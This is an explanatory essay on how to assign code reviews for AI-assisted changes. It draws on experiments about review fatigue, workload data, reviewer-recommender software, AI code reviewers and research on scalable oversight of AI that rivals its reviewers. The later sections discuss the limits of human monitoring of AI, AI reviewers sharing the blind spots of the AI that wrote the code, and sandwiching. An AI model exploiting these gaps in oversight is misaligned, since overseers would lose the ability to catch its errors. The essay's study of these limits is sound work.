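If attention fades during a review, people should miss more in the last file than in the first. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of about 50 lines each. Two of the files each contained a planted defect. One gave a 10% discount only to customers above membership level 2, when customers at level 2 should have received it too. In the other, a missing instruction doubled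 the cost of shipping to the United Kingdom. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference was statistically significant only for the discount defect, but the difference for the shipping defect was in the same direction. With both defects combined, participants found 57% of the defects in the first file and 40% of those in the last. About three quarters of participants said that a defect's position had not influenced whether they found it.

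Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed more in the last file because they spent less time on it, not because they were tired. The review was also fairly small, with only five short files. An engineer reading her sixth change of the afternoon may be much less alert, but the experiment did not test that.

Experience made no detectable difference to whether people found either defect. Total review time didn't predict success either, unlike in Baum's experiment. Fregnan and colleagues did not report whether experience made people less sensitive to a file's position, which a company would want to know about its senior reviewers.

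The same researchers found a matching pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Files later in a pull request received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test. The data don't measure how many defects reviewers missed.

### Volume and waiting times

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that AI has moved the bottleneck in software engineering from writing code to checking it. His evidence includes figures showing that reviews take 441.5% longer and that 31.3% more changes go ahead without review. Both figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams.

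Faros used two years of records from 22,000 developers. For each team, it compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use with the two with the highest:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median wait before the first review | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Average size of a change, in lines | +51.3% |
| Average number of files edited per change | +59.7% |
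| Review comments per change | +25% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |

Time in review comes from the software that teams use to track tasks, so it can include hours when a task was marked "in review" but nobody was reading the code. The recorded time could rise even if reviewers spent less time reading each change. The 31.3% figure is a relative increase in the share of changes that nobody reviewed. If 10% of changes had no review before, about 13% would have none afterwards.

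Osmani's summary wrongly says the defect rate per developer rose "from 9% to 54%". In the original, bugs per developer rose by 54%. The 9% is the increase in Faros's previous report, which used different data.

Changes grew by 51% but review comments grew by only 25%, so there were roughly 17% fewer comments per line. Human comments per line have probably fallen further, because AI agents went from reviewing none of the changes to reviewing a quarter of them, and they tend to write more comments than people. This could be because people were reading less closely or because more of the code needed no comment.

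Faros's comparison can't show that AI caused any of these changes, because other things may have changed at the same companies over two years. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures that stayed the same are missing. Its report calls the extra reviewing a "tax" on senior engineers, but this is an argument about who can do such work, and the report gives no figures by rank.

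The Faros figures also don't show that reviewers approve changes because colleagues are waiting. The Mozilla records come closer to showing this. Reviewers there missed more bugs when they had more requests waiting, but the study couldn't show whether they had hurried. Assigning reviews by workload could even out the queues, but not by much if only five people are allowed to approve changes.

GitHub records give a mixed picture of whether people are checking AI's work less. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-authored changes accepted in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the figure for human-written changes. But they also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes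 now get a human review but each review is shallower.

Most of Agarwal and colleagues' paper is about what practitioners believe. The researchers used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. A common claim is that a heavy load makes reviewers look less deeply and care less about doing the job well. One writer says that an engineer with 200 AI-generated changes to review in a few weeks is "skimming, not reading". Another complains of seniors "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". The researchers present these claims as hypotheses to test and did not measure how many defects anyone missed.

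### A rushed senior and an unhurried peer

A simple model shows how a lack of time can cancel out greater skill. It is only illustrative, and the values for skill are invented. Suppose that the chance of finding a given defect is

chance of finding a defect = 1 − e^(−kt)

where *t* is the time spent on the change in hours and *k* is the reviewer's skill. The formula assumes that a reviewer searches at a steady rate and is always equally likely to notice a remaining defect in the next minute. The first few minutes therefore find the most, and no reviewer ever quite reaches 100%.

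The online shop now produces thirty AI-assisted changes a day, and each needs an hour of review. Under the sign-off rule, they all go to Ruth and four other seniors, who each have two hours a day for reviewing. Together they have ten hours, or 20 minutes per change.

| Reviewer | Skill (*k*) | Time | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed senior | 1.5 | 20 minutes | 39% |
| Senior with more time | 1.5 | 40 minutes | 63% |
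| Unhurried senior | 1.5 | 60 minutes | 78% |
| Unhurried peer | 1.0 | 60 minutes | 63% |
| Rushed peer | 1.0 | 20 minutes | 28% |

Ruth, a senior reviewer, is 50% more skilled than a mid-level peer, but the peer finds far more errors because the peer has 60 minutes for the review and Ruth has 20. To match the peer, she would need either 40 minutes or three times the peer's skill.

The comparison is a little unfair to the seniors, because the peers together spend thirty hours a day on changes that the seniors have to cover in ten. The seniors find more errors when given equal time, but the rule fails in this example because there are too few of them.

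If the seniors refused to hurry, they would review ten changes a day properly and add twenty to the queue. After ten working days the queue would hold 200 changes, and a new one would wait 20 working days for review. Most managers would tell them to speed up long before then.

The outcome is better if senior approval is added to ordinary review. When a peer spends an hour on a change and Ruth then spends 20 minutes, together they find 78% of the defects, as long as Ruth is no more likely to miss the defects the peer missed than any others. But the peer may take less care, knowing that a senior will also check the change. If the peer spends only half an hour on it, the two of them find 63%, the same share the peer would have found alone in an hour.

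The model leaves out several things that could change the result. For example, a peer might never see some defects, however long they looked, if, say, only Ruth remembers how a similar change broke the payment system three years ago. If more than about 38% of the defects were invisible to the peer and none were invisible to Ruth, she would find more in 20 minutes than the peer would in an hour.

The calculation also leaves out the time reviewers need to work out what a change is for before they can spot anything wrong with it. If that takes ten minutes, Ruth's share drops from 39% to 22%, while the peer's drops only from 63% to 57%. A peer who wrote half the files might not need that time.

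Rushing may also do less harm than the formula implies. For a change of 200 lines, an hour's review matches the speed recommended in Paulk's data, while a 20-minute review means reading 600 lines an hour. Under the formula, the faster review lowers the share of defects Ruth finds by 38 percentage points. In Paulk's statistical models, the same increase in speed corresponds to a drop of only about 7 to 13 points. If his figures applied to her, she would still find between 64% and 71% of the defects in 20 minutes, slightly more than the unhurried peer.

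His figures may be too low for hurried reviews because he fitted straight lines to data that included some very slow reviews, where extra time probably adds little. But they show that a rushed senior doesn't always catch fewer errors than an unhurried peer. The result depends on how quickly error detection falls as reviewers read faster, and no published study seems to have measured this for seniors reviewing AI-written code.

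### Where the next seniors come from

A company that runs short of senior reviewers can hire more, but they won't know its files, and someone must have trained them. AI may make that training harder. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could find errors in code, work out what code did and explain the ideas behind the library.

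The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to code review. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

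Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, so the result may also apply to experienced engineers. A senior engineer who uses AI to work with an unfamiliar library may learn less about it and later be worse at reviewing code that uses it.

Learning seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

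The experiment covered one library, and participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the results can't show whether the gap would last or whether someone who learns the job with AI becomes a worse reviewer five years later. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as they could, which may have discouraged people from studying the AI's code.

Engineers also learn by reviewing other people's code, and a sign-off rule can take that practice away. Suppose the shop has twenty engineers below senior rank who used to share the thirty daily reviews equally with the five seniors, so that each did about six a week. If senior sign-off replaced ordinary review, the twenty would do none. If it were added to ordinary review, they would keep the practice, but every change would need two reviews.

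Many practitioners also worry that overloaded reviewers learn and teach less. In the theory that Agarwal and colleagues drew from these practitioners' writing, reviewers improve by examining code closely, so a heavy load that makes reviews shallow also slows how fast they improve. Less skilled reviewers then catch fewer errors, even when they have time. Shallow reviews also pass on less knowledge from seniors to juniors. Ruth may have time to approve or reject a change in 20 minutes, but not to explain to its author why time zones have caused trouble before.

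The evidence on whether practice makes people better reviewers is mixed. In the vacation-software experiment, people who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability. In Fregnan's experiment, frequent reviewers were less likely to find the shipping defect, and review frequency had no clear relationship with finding the discount defect. Neither experiment assigned people to practice, so we can't tell from them how practice affects reviewing.

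For *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed ten senior engineers and ten juniors with at most a year of full-time work. Both groups were concerned about losing skills and not understanding their code. The seniors thought that people grow through trial and error. The juniors said they asked AI basic questions but still needed to talk to people to understand the wider context. These findings are the opinions of 20 people and don't measure what anyone had learned.

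Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors record and justify their most important prompts, and that seniors review these along with the code. This could help juniors learn to judge AI's work for themselves. It would also take more of the seniors' time, so the shop could adopt it only if other engineers took over some of Ruth's reviews.

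## What can decide who checks a change, other than rank?

If the online shop takes some reviews away from Ruth, it needs another way to assign them. It could go by what each engineer knows and how busy they are, or by how much damage the change could do. It could also focus less on who reads a change and more on improving the review process, with clearer instructions, a second reader, an AI reviewer or better tests. Researchers have studied some of these options far better than others, and only a few of the studies counted defects.

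### Software that suggests a reviewer

A reviewer recommender is a program that scores each possible reviewer of a change and suggests the one with the highest score. The simplest kind bases the score on each person's share of past commits to the changed files. If a colleague made 10 of a file's 40 commits, she scores 0.25.

Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, compared nine such programs. One of them, WhoDo, came from Microsoft and takes workload into account. It adds up how often someone has changed or reviewed the files and the folders around them, gives recent work more weight, and divides the total by a penalty for the reviews that person already has open:

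score = recent work on the files and folders ÷ e^(0.5 × open reviews)

Each extra open review divides the score by about 1.65. Suppose Ruth's past work on some files is worth 10 points and a mid-level colleague's is worth 2. If Ruth has six reviews open, her score drops to about 0.5. The colleague, with one open, scores 1.2 and is assigned the review.

The researchers replayed more than 80,000 past reviews from five large open-source projects, including Rust and Kubernetes. In each review, they replaced one randomly chosen reviewer with the program's top suggestion, then compared the results with what really happened.

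| Whom the program favors | Familiarity with the files | Concentration of workload | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have reviewed the files most | +15% | +7% | +60% |
| People who contribute most steadily to the project | +16% | +13% | −18% |
| People who would learn most from the review | −41% | −20% | +72% |
| People with recent work on the files and few open reviews (WhoDo) | +7% | −11% | +46% |
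| A combination (SofiaWL) | +3% | −12% | −28% |

The measure that Hajari and colleagues call "expertise" is the share of a change's files that its reviewers had worked on before, so it measures familiarity with the files. A file is at risk if at most one active developer has ever changed or reviewed it, because knowledge of the file could be lost if that person leaves.

Always choosing whoever knows the files best gives each change a well-informed reviewer but leaves the knowledge with a few people. The WhoDo method spreads the work more evenly, but often assigns it to people who soon leave the project. The SofiaWL program uses WhoDo unless any file in the change is known by only one or two people. In that case, it picks someone who would learn from the review and is likely to stay.

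A sign-off rule instead concentrates reviews on fewer people. In these projects, the busiest 20% of reviewers already did about 80% of the reviews. Reviewing also protected the projects from losing knowledge. On average, 80% of files were at risk of knowledge loss when only authors were counted as knowing a file, compared with 33% when reviewers were counted too. A company that sends every AI-assisted change to the same five people would lose much of that protection.

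This research didn't count defects, which is its obvious weakness. It assumes that people who know the files review them better, and project records give mixed evidence for that. AI could make the scores less reliable, since people may get credit for committing code they didn't work out themselves. Rank has the same problem and is much harder to correct, whereas a company that learns which reviewers let defects through can quickly adjust a formula.

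### Telling reviewers what to look for

A short instruction produced one of the largest improvements in any review experiment. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' private details to a log file if the database failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can now break quickly.

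The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instruction. The other three read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a vulnerability. Of these three, one also received a general checklist of 22 items, and another received a tailored checklist with only the seven items relevant to the change.

| Instruction | People | Found the log fault | Found the MD5 fault |
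|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Across both faults, the instruction alone raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%. The paper's statement that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability refers to the odds; the detection rate rose about four and a half times. Years of professional experience made no detectable difference.

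The checklists added no measurable benefit, but a modest one is still possible. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably pick up only an increase in detection of about 30 percentage points or more. Some participants also lacked the knowledge to use the list. One had a checklist and still judged MD5 to be "a good choice".

It might also distract reviewers from other faults, such as the wrong delivery date. This experiment couldn't measure that effect because the researchers had removed other faults from the code. Most changes in daily work contain no vulnerability, so people might also stop noticing an instruction that appears on every one. The shop could reduce both problems by attaching the instruction only to changes that involve logins, payments or personal data. OpenAI similarly suggests that customers focus its AI reviewer on passwords and other secrets, login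 code, and changes to outside software that the program relies on.

### Holding back risky changes

Some companies have required extra review for their most important systems, including Mozilla with its super reviews and, reportedly, Amazon in its 90-day reset. Such rules are easy to follow, but they require the same review for a corrected spelling mistake in the checkout code as for a rewrite of the payment system.

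A risk score makes finer distinctions. To build one, a company takes its past changes and marks those that later caused a bug or an outage, using incident reports or a tracing method such as SZZ. It then fits a statistical model to facts available before each change went ahead, such as how many lines and files it touched and how often those files had failed. The model estimates the probability that a new change will cause trouble, and any change above a chosen threshold has to wait for more review or testing.

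Suppose 12 of the shop's 600 changes a month would cause a failure, and half of those 12 are among the riskiest 10% by score. If the shop held back that 10%, the seniors would have 60 changes a month to check, or three a day. The five seniors have ten hours a day between them, so they could spend more than three hours on each change, compared with 20 minutes under the sign-off rule. But the other six faulty changes would be among the 540 that went through as usual.

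At Datadog, a monitoring software company, an AI tool checks pull requests for signs of an attack, rather than for ordinary mistakes, and alerts security engineers, who can investigate immediately. These engineers get the work because of their expertise, and only when the tool finds something suspicious.

Datadog reports that the tool was more than 99.3% accurate on several hundred pull requests. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and harmless changes, was above 93.5%. It must have caught at least 87% of the malicious changes, even if it judged every harmless one correctly. The company also reports a false alarm rate of 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, which it can't have measured on a few hundred changes. These figures don't show how well a score would predict an honest mistake about time zones.

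Risk scores can also miss new kinds of failure because they are based on past ones. SZZ overlooks many bugs caused by missing code, so a model trained on its results may rate such omissions as safe. A very small change may score low and still affect every order. To cover such cases, the shop could combine the score with a short list of systems where every change gets extra review.

### Two ordinary readers or one better one

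Two reviewers can find more defects than one more skilled reviewer. If each finds 40% of the defects, independently of the other, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and find 64%, compared with 55% for a more skilled reviewer working alone.

The gain shrinks if both readers have the same blind spots. Suppose that some defects are invisible to both of them, and that each still finds 40% of all defects. If *v* is the share that they are able to see, together they find

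share found = 0.8 − 0.16 ÷ *v*

| Defects invisible to both | Found by the two together |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 25% | 59% |
| 36% | 55% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 60% | 40% |

The better reviewer finds more defects than the pair does if more than 36% of the defects are invisible to both members of the pair. At 60%, the two members find exactly the same defects.

The vacation-software experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Reviewers found the SQL injection 65% of the time and the negative-number fault 21% of the time, an average of 43%. If the two faults had been equally easy to find, two reviewers would have found 68% of them between them. Because one was much harder, two randomly chosen reviewers would have found 88% of the SQL injections but only 38% of the negative-number faults, an average of 63%. That loss of about five percentage points is fairly small, but it would probably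 be larger for two people on the same team, who learned the system from each other and may share its wrong assumptions.

A second reviewer also takes time, and the first may check less carefully knowing that someone else will look at the change. Under the time-and-skill model in the previous section, one reviewer who finds 40% of errors would also find 64% if given twice as long. A second reviewer is therefore most valuable if they notice different things. The shop could pair someone who knows the delivery files with someone who knows security, give them different instructions, and hide each reviewer's comments from the other until both have finished.

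### AI reviewers

AI is now the cheapest option for a second review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that changes at the internet infrastructure company often waited hours for a first review before it built an AI reviewer. Anthropic launched a set of review agents in beta in November 2026, according to Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026).

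Most of the evidence on how well these tools work in daily use concerns what authors do with their comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI deliberately accepted that it would miss more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Its aim is to raise an issue only when this comes out positive:

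P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten, then a comment is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a typing error that would waste at most a minute of anyone's time is never worth making.

Open-source developers seem less willing to accept an AI reviewer's comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, from September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. They rejected more than a third of the comments about how the code functioned because those comments were invalid. Acceptance increased over the period.

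But developers replied to only 31,073 of 332,693 comments. The acceptance rate for all comments could be anywhere from 3%, if developers ignored the rest, to 94%, if they silently accepted them. The figure also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which counted changes to the code, not replies. Neither figure measures what share of the defects the tools caught, though the tests of Claude Opus 5 described earlier came closer to doing so.

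OpenAI has since begun putting every engineer's pull request through an automated security review that can block it without a person being involved, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack. The summary describes OpenAI's review models as "superhuman" on tests of correctness and security, but gives no scores. OpenAI's own account from December 2025 describes its reviewer only as leaving comments. The company doesn't appear to have published how many defects the newer system stops or how often it blocks sound code.

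Wrongly blocking a change wastes more time than leaving a bad comment. In the example above, if a false alarm wasted two hours instead of ten minutes, the AI's warning would need about a 69% chance of being right to justify blocking the change. Catching a security hole that might expose every customer's address could also prevent much more harm, which may be why OpenAI reportedly started with security.

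The most serious objection to AI review is that the reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and on 53% of its comments on human-written changes. In a separate test using known issues, the reviewer consistently found more of them in human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both, and the rates at which developers acted on its comments are at least fairly close. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, in which 47% said their organizations used AI agents to review code that those agents had written. Using a different company's model might help.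 *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) suggests that models notice different things, though lists made up mostly of false alarms would barely overlap either.

Who checks a change can also depend on who answers for the code. GitHub has described the pull request as a contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". Some companies have started to relax this requirement. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, explains how Rewind, which was merging about forty pull requests a day, lets AI approve some of them. A more cautious option is to use AI as a filter, so that an author could request human review only after the change had passed the AI check. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes an attempt to build such a filter for a single team, starting by having Claude identify the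 team's strongest reviewers.

A filter may not free up much time. Researchers with Microsoft affiliations surveyed 2,590 developers, who said that AI made their reviews faster and better. But those who used it had at least as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study. These are opinions, and the busiest developers may have been the most eager to try AI review.

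Rank may also not help much in judging the AI's comments. In a talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher said that even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to tell whether comments on other people's code were correct. The engineer who maintains the files may be a better choice.

### Defects that appear when the code runs

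Some defects are much easier to find by running the program than by reading it. An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The shop could have a test that orders a parcel from Auckland late on a Sunday and checks the promised date. This test would catch the time-zone defect in seconds and run again on every later change.

Staged release limits the damage from defects that get past both tests and reviewers. A company releases new code to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for errors, and then extends or withdraws the release. Amazon's outage of 2 March reportedly lost 120,000 orders. If the fault had reached only 1% of customers before someone stopped it, the loss would have been closer to 1,200. In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, the company said its systems had let the mistake spread too far, a problem that a more senior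 reviewer would not have solved.

A staged release works best for defects that cause frequent, visible errors. Suppose the shop takes 50,000 orders a day and the new code handles 1% of them, or 500. A defect that breaks one order in 100 has a 99% chance of showing up on the first day, but one that breaks an order in 10,000 has only a 5% chance. The holiday defect would not appear until the next public holiday. A security hole may cause no errors until an attacker finds it, and withdrawing the code won't recover stolen data.

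Tests have a different weakness, because the AI that wrote the code may also write the tests. If it misunderstood the delivery rule, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass. Kaufman and Murali's experiment showed that people can't be relied on to notice. A better approach is for someone who knows the delivery rules, and who might not be an engineer, to write down a few orders and their correct delivery dates before the AI starts.

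### Where a senior reader still makes sense

The case for a senior reviewer is strongest when a change involves a design decision. Suppose an AI-assisted change to a shop's software stores delivery times without their time zones. The tests pass and no customer complains. Two years later the shop opens a warehouse abroad, and nobody can tell what the old times mean. An engineer who has fixed this problem before might object as soon as they read the change.

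It is plausible that senior reviewers prevent more design problems than their colleagues do, but the evidence is weak. Experiments on code review count defects that exist on the day of the review, and a poor design may not cause a defect for years. Nobody seems to have measured whether senior reviewers prevent more of these later defects.

If senior reviewers do catch more errors, the shop should consult them before the AI writes the code, while the plan is still easy to change. Half an hour with Ruth at that stage might help more than her approval at the end. Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, argues that people should now give more attention to early discussions of intent and design. In the Microsoft-affiliated survey, the strategies that developers rated most helpful also came before a human reviewer opened the pull request.

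Senior engineers may also be the best choice when a change affects how several systems interact. The strongest evidence is that changes needing Mozilla's super review had a lower rate of missed bugs, although the extra reviewer could explain some or all of the difference. Baum's experiment gives less support. Professional experience was barely more closely related to finding defects spread over several places than to finding other defects, though his participants were new to the program.

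Any advantage here may also shrink as AI reviewers improve. In *GPT-6 Astra in code review*, Thorelli and Al-Hossami (2026) report that OpenAI's model caught about 4% more labeled bugs in CodeRabbit's tests, and they say it could find faults outside the changed lines. The gain is small, and these are early results from a vendor's own tests.

For now, a change that connects the order database to the delivery system should probably go to someone who has worked on both. At the shop, that might well be a senior engineer, but not Ruth, who has never opened the delivery files. She could still check the database half.

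## What does this imply for supervising AI that is as skilled as its reviewers?

Every way of choosing a reviewer assumes that someone at the company can recognize a mistake. This assumption becomes less certain as AI improves. If an AI writes better code than anyone at the online shop, Ruth may reject a correct change because she misunderstands it, or approve a faulty one because its fault is subtler than any she has seen.

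Supervising AI that is as skilled as its reviewers is the problem of scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task needs. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training AI.

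Code review fits both definitions. A few people have to approve more work than they could have written themselves, and much of it now comes from AI that is better than they are at parts of the job. Code review is also useful to study because companies do it every day, and some of the defects that reviewers miss are found later.

### Skill helps most when the AI is wrong

The best support for choosing more skilled overseers comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers planted a "silent" defect in the agent's code, meaning one that the automated checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

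| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The trend was statistically significant, but the least and most skilled groups were small. The advanced programmers fixed 8 of 14 defects. The researchers counted defects fixed, so skill may have helped programmers repair defects as well as detect them. Nobody in the study was older than 35, so the result supports choosing people for their skill but provides little evidence about whether long service helps. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

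Participants could not tell when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in their solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Radiologists have faced a similar test. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of images that each group rated correctly:

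| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group, but still got more than half of the images wrong. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing a helpful hint. The AI was fictional, and a real one might be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40.

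A smaller study found that false alarms from AI swayed inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

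With so few readers, chance could explain why the two studies disagree. The tasks also differed. When an AI wrongly marks a blood vessel, an expert can examine that vessel and dismiss the mark, but a wrong overall rating gives the expert no specific place to check. If that difference matters, an AI code reviewer that names the faulty line should mislead experts less than one that only calls a change safe.

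Radiologists' experience is largely practice at reading images, which is the task in these studies. Seniority is a less reliable measure of practice at code review, so the radiologists' results probably make seniority look more useful than it would be at the shop.

### When the overseer is the one who is wrong

Skill helps only while the overseer can tell right output from wrong. As AI makes fewer mistakes, even a good overseer's objections become less reliable. If *p* is the share of the AI's output that is wrong, *s* the share of wrong output that the overseer rejects, and *f* the share of correct output that the overseer rejects by mistake, then

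share of rejections that are justified = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones. The table compares them with a hypothetical expert who rejects 80% of the wrong assertions and 5% of the correct ones.

| Share of AI output that is wrong | Justified rejections, programmers | Justified rejections, expert |
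|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 94% |
| 20% | 32% | 80% |
| 5% | 9% | 46% |
| 1% | 2% | 14% |

When one output in twenty is wrong, more than half of the expert's rejections are mistakes. The real figures would probably be worse, because the table is calculated as if the expert finds the last few errors as easily as the earlier ones. Rejections can still be worthwhile if they only lead to a second look, but they do harm if the author then tries to fix code that was already correct.

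In physics, AI has already become as skilled as its reviewers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in every such case the AI's answer was correct.

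*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by AI on six widely used physics tests. Only 19 were real errors. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was at fault, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, sometimes only because the AI had written it in a different but equivalent form. Faulty official answers are most likely to show up where a strong model keeps disagreeing with them, so these figures don't mean that most official answers were wrong.

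The experts in these two studies were still useful because, on a second look, they could see that the AI was right, which someone without their training could not have done. But their first judgment was unreliable, and they needed a specific disagreement to make them look again.

### More output, the same people

Suppose the shop's output of AI-assisted changes rises from thirty a day to 300. Its five seniors still have ten hours a day between them for reviewing, so each change gets two minutes. With twice as many seniors, each change would get four. Stricter standards for reviewers would leave less time per change, because fewer people would meet them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on how people could keep up with everything that automated AI research produces, including its code and experiments.

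People also tend to oversee AI in time-consuming ways. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Later they proposed checking only some tests, such as those with unusual answers or zero or full marks. That saves time, but it depends on knowing where the AI is likely to go wrong.

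When no single person can judge a whole task, several people may each be able to judge part of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using experts who can only rule an answer out. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't the heart. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. If they rule out the AI's answer 5% of the time, the AI must be wrong about three times as often, or 15% of the time. This gives a fair estimate of the AI's overall accuracy but doesn't identify most of its mistakes, so the shop could use it to decide how much to trust an AI, but not which changes to block.

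### Sandwiching

To test a method of supervising AI, researchers need to know whether the supervisors reached the right answer. They can't check this when the AI is better than everyone at the task. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the AI without the experts' help until they are satisfied with its work, and then the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers improve the method and try again. They hope to develop a method reliable enough to use on an AI whose work no expert could grade.

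At the shop, engineers who had never seen the delivery system could supervise an AI as it changed the code, and the people who wrote the system could grade the outcome.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified test that used published answers in place of the experts. Participants could chat with the AI but not retrain it. One task used exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about a 5,000-word story and gave participants five minutes to answer, too little time to read the story.

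| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone | 57% | 59% |
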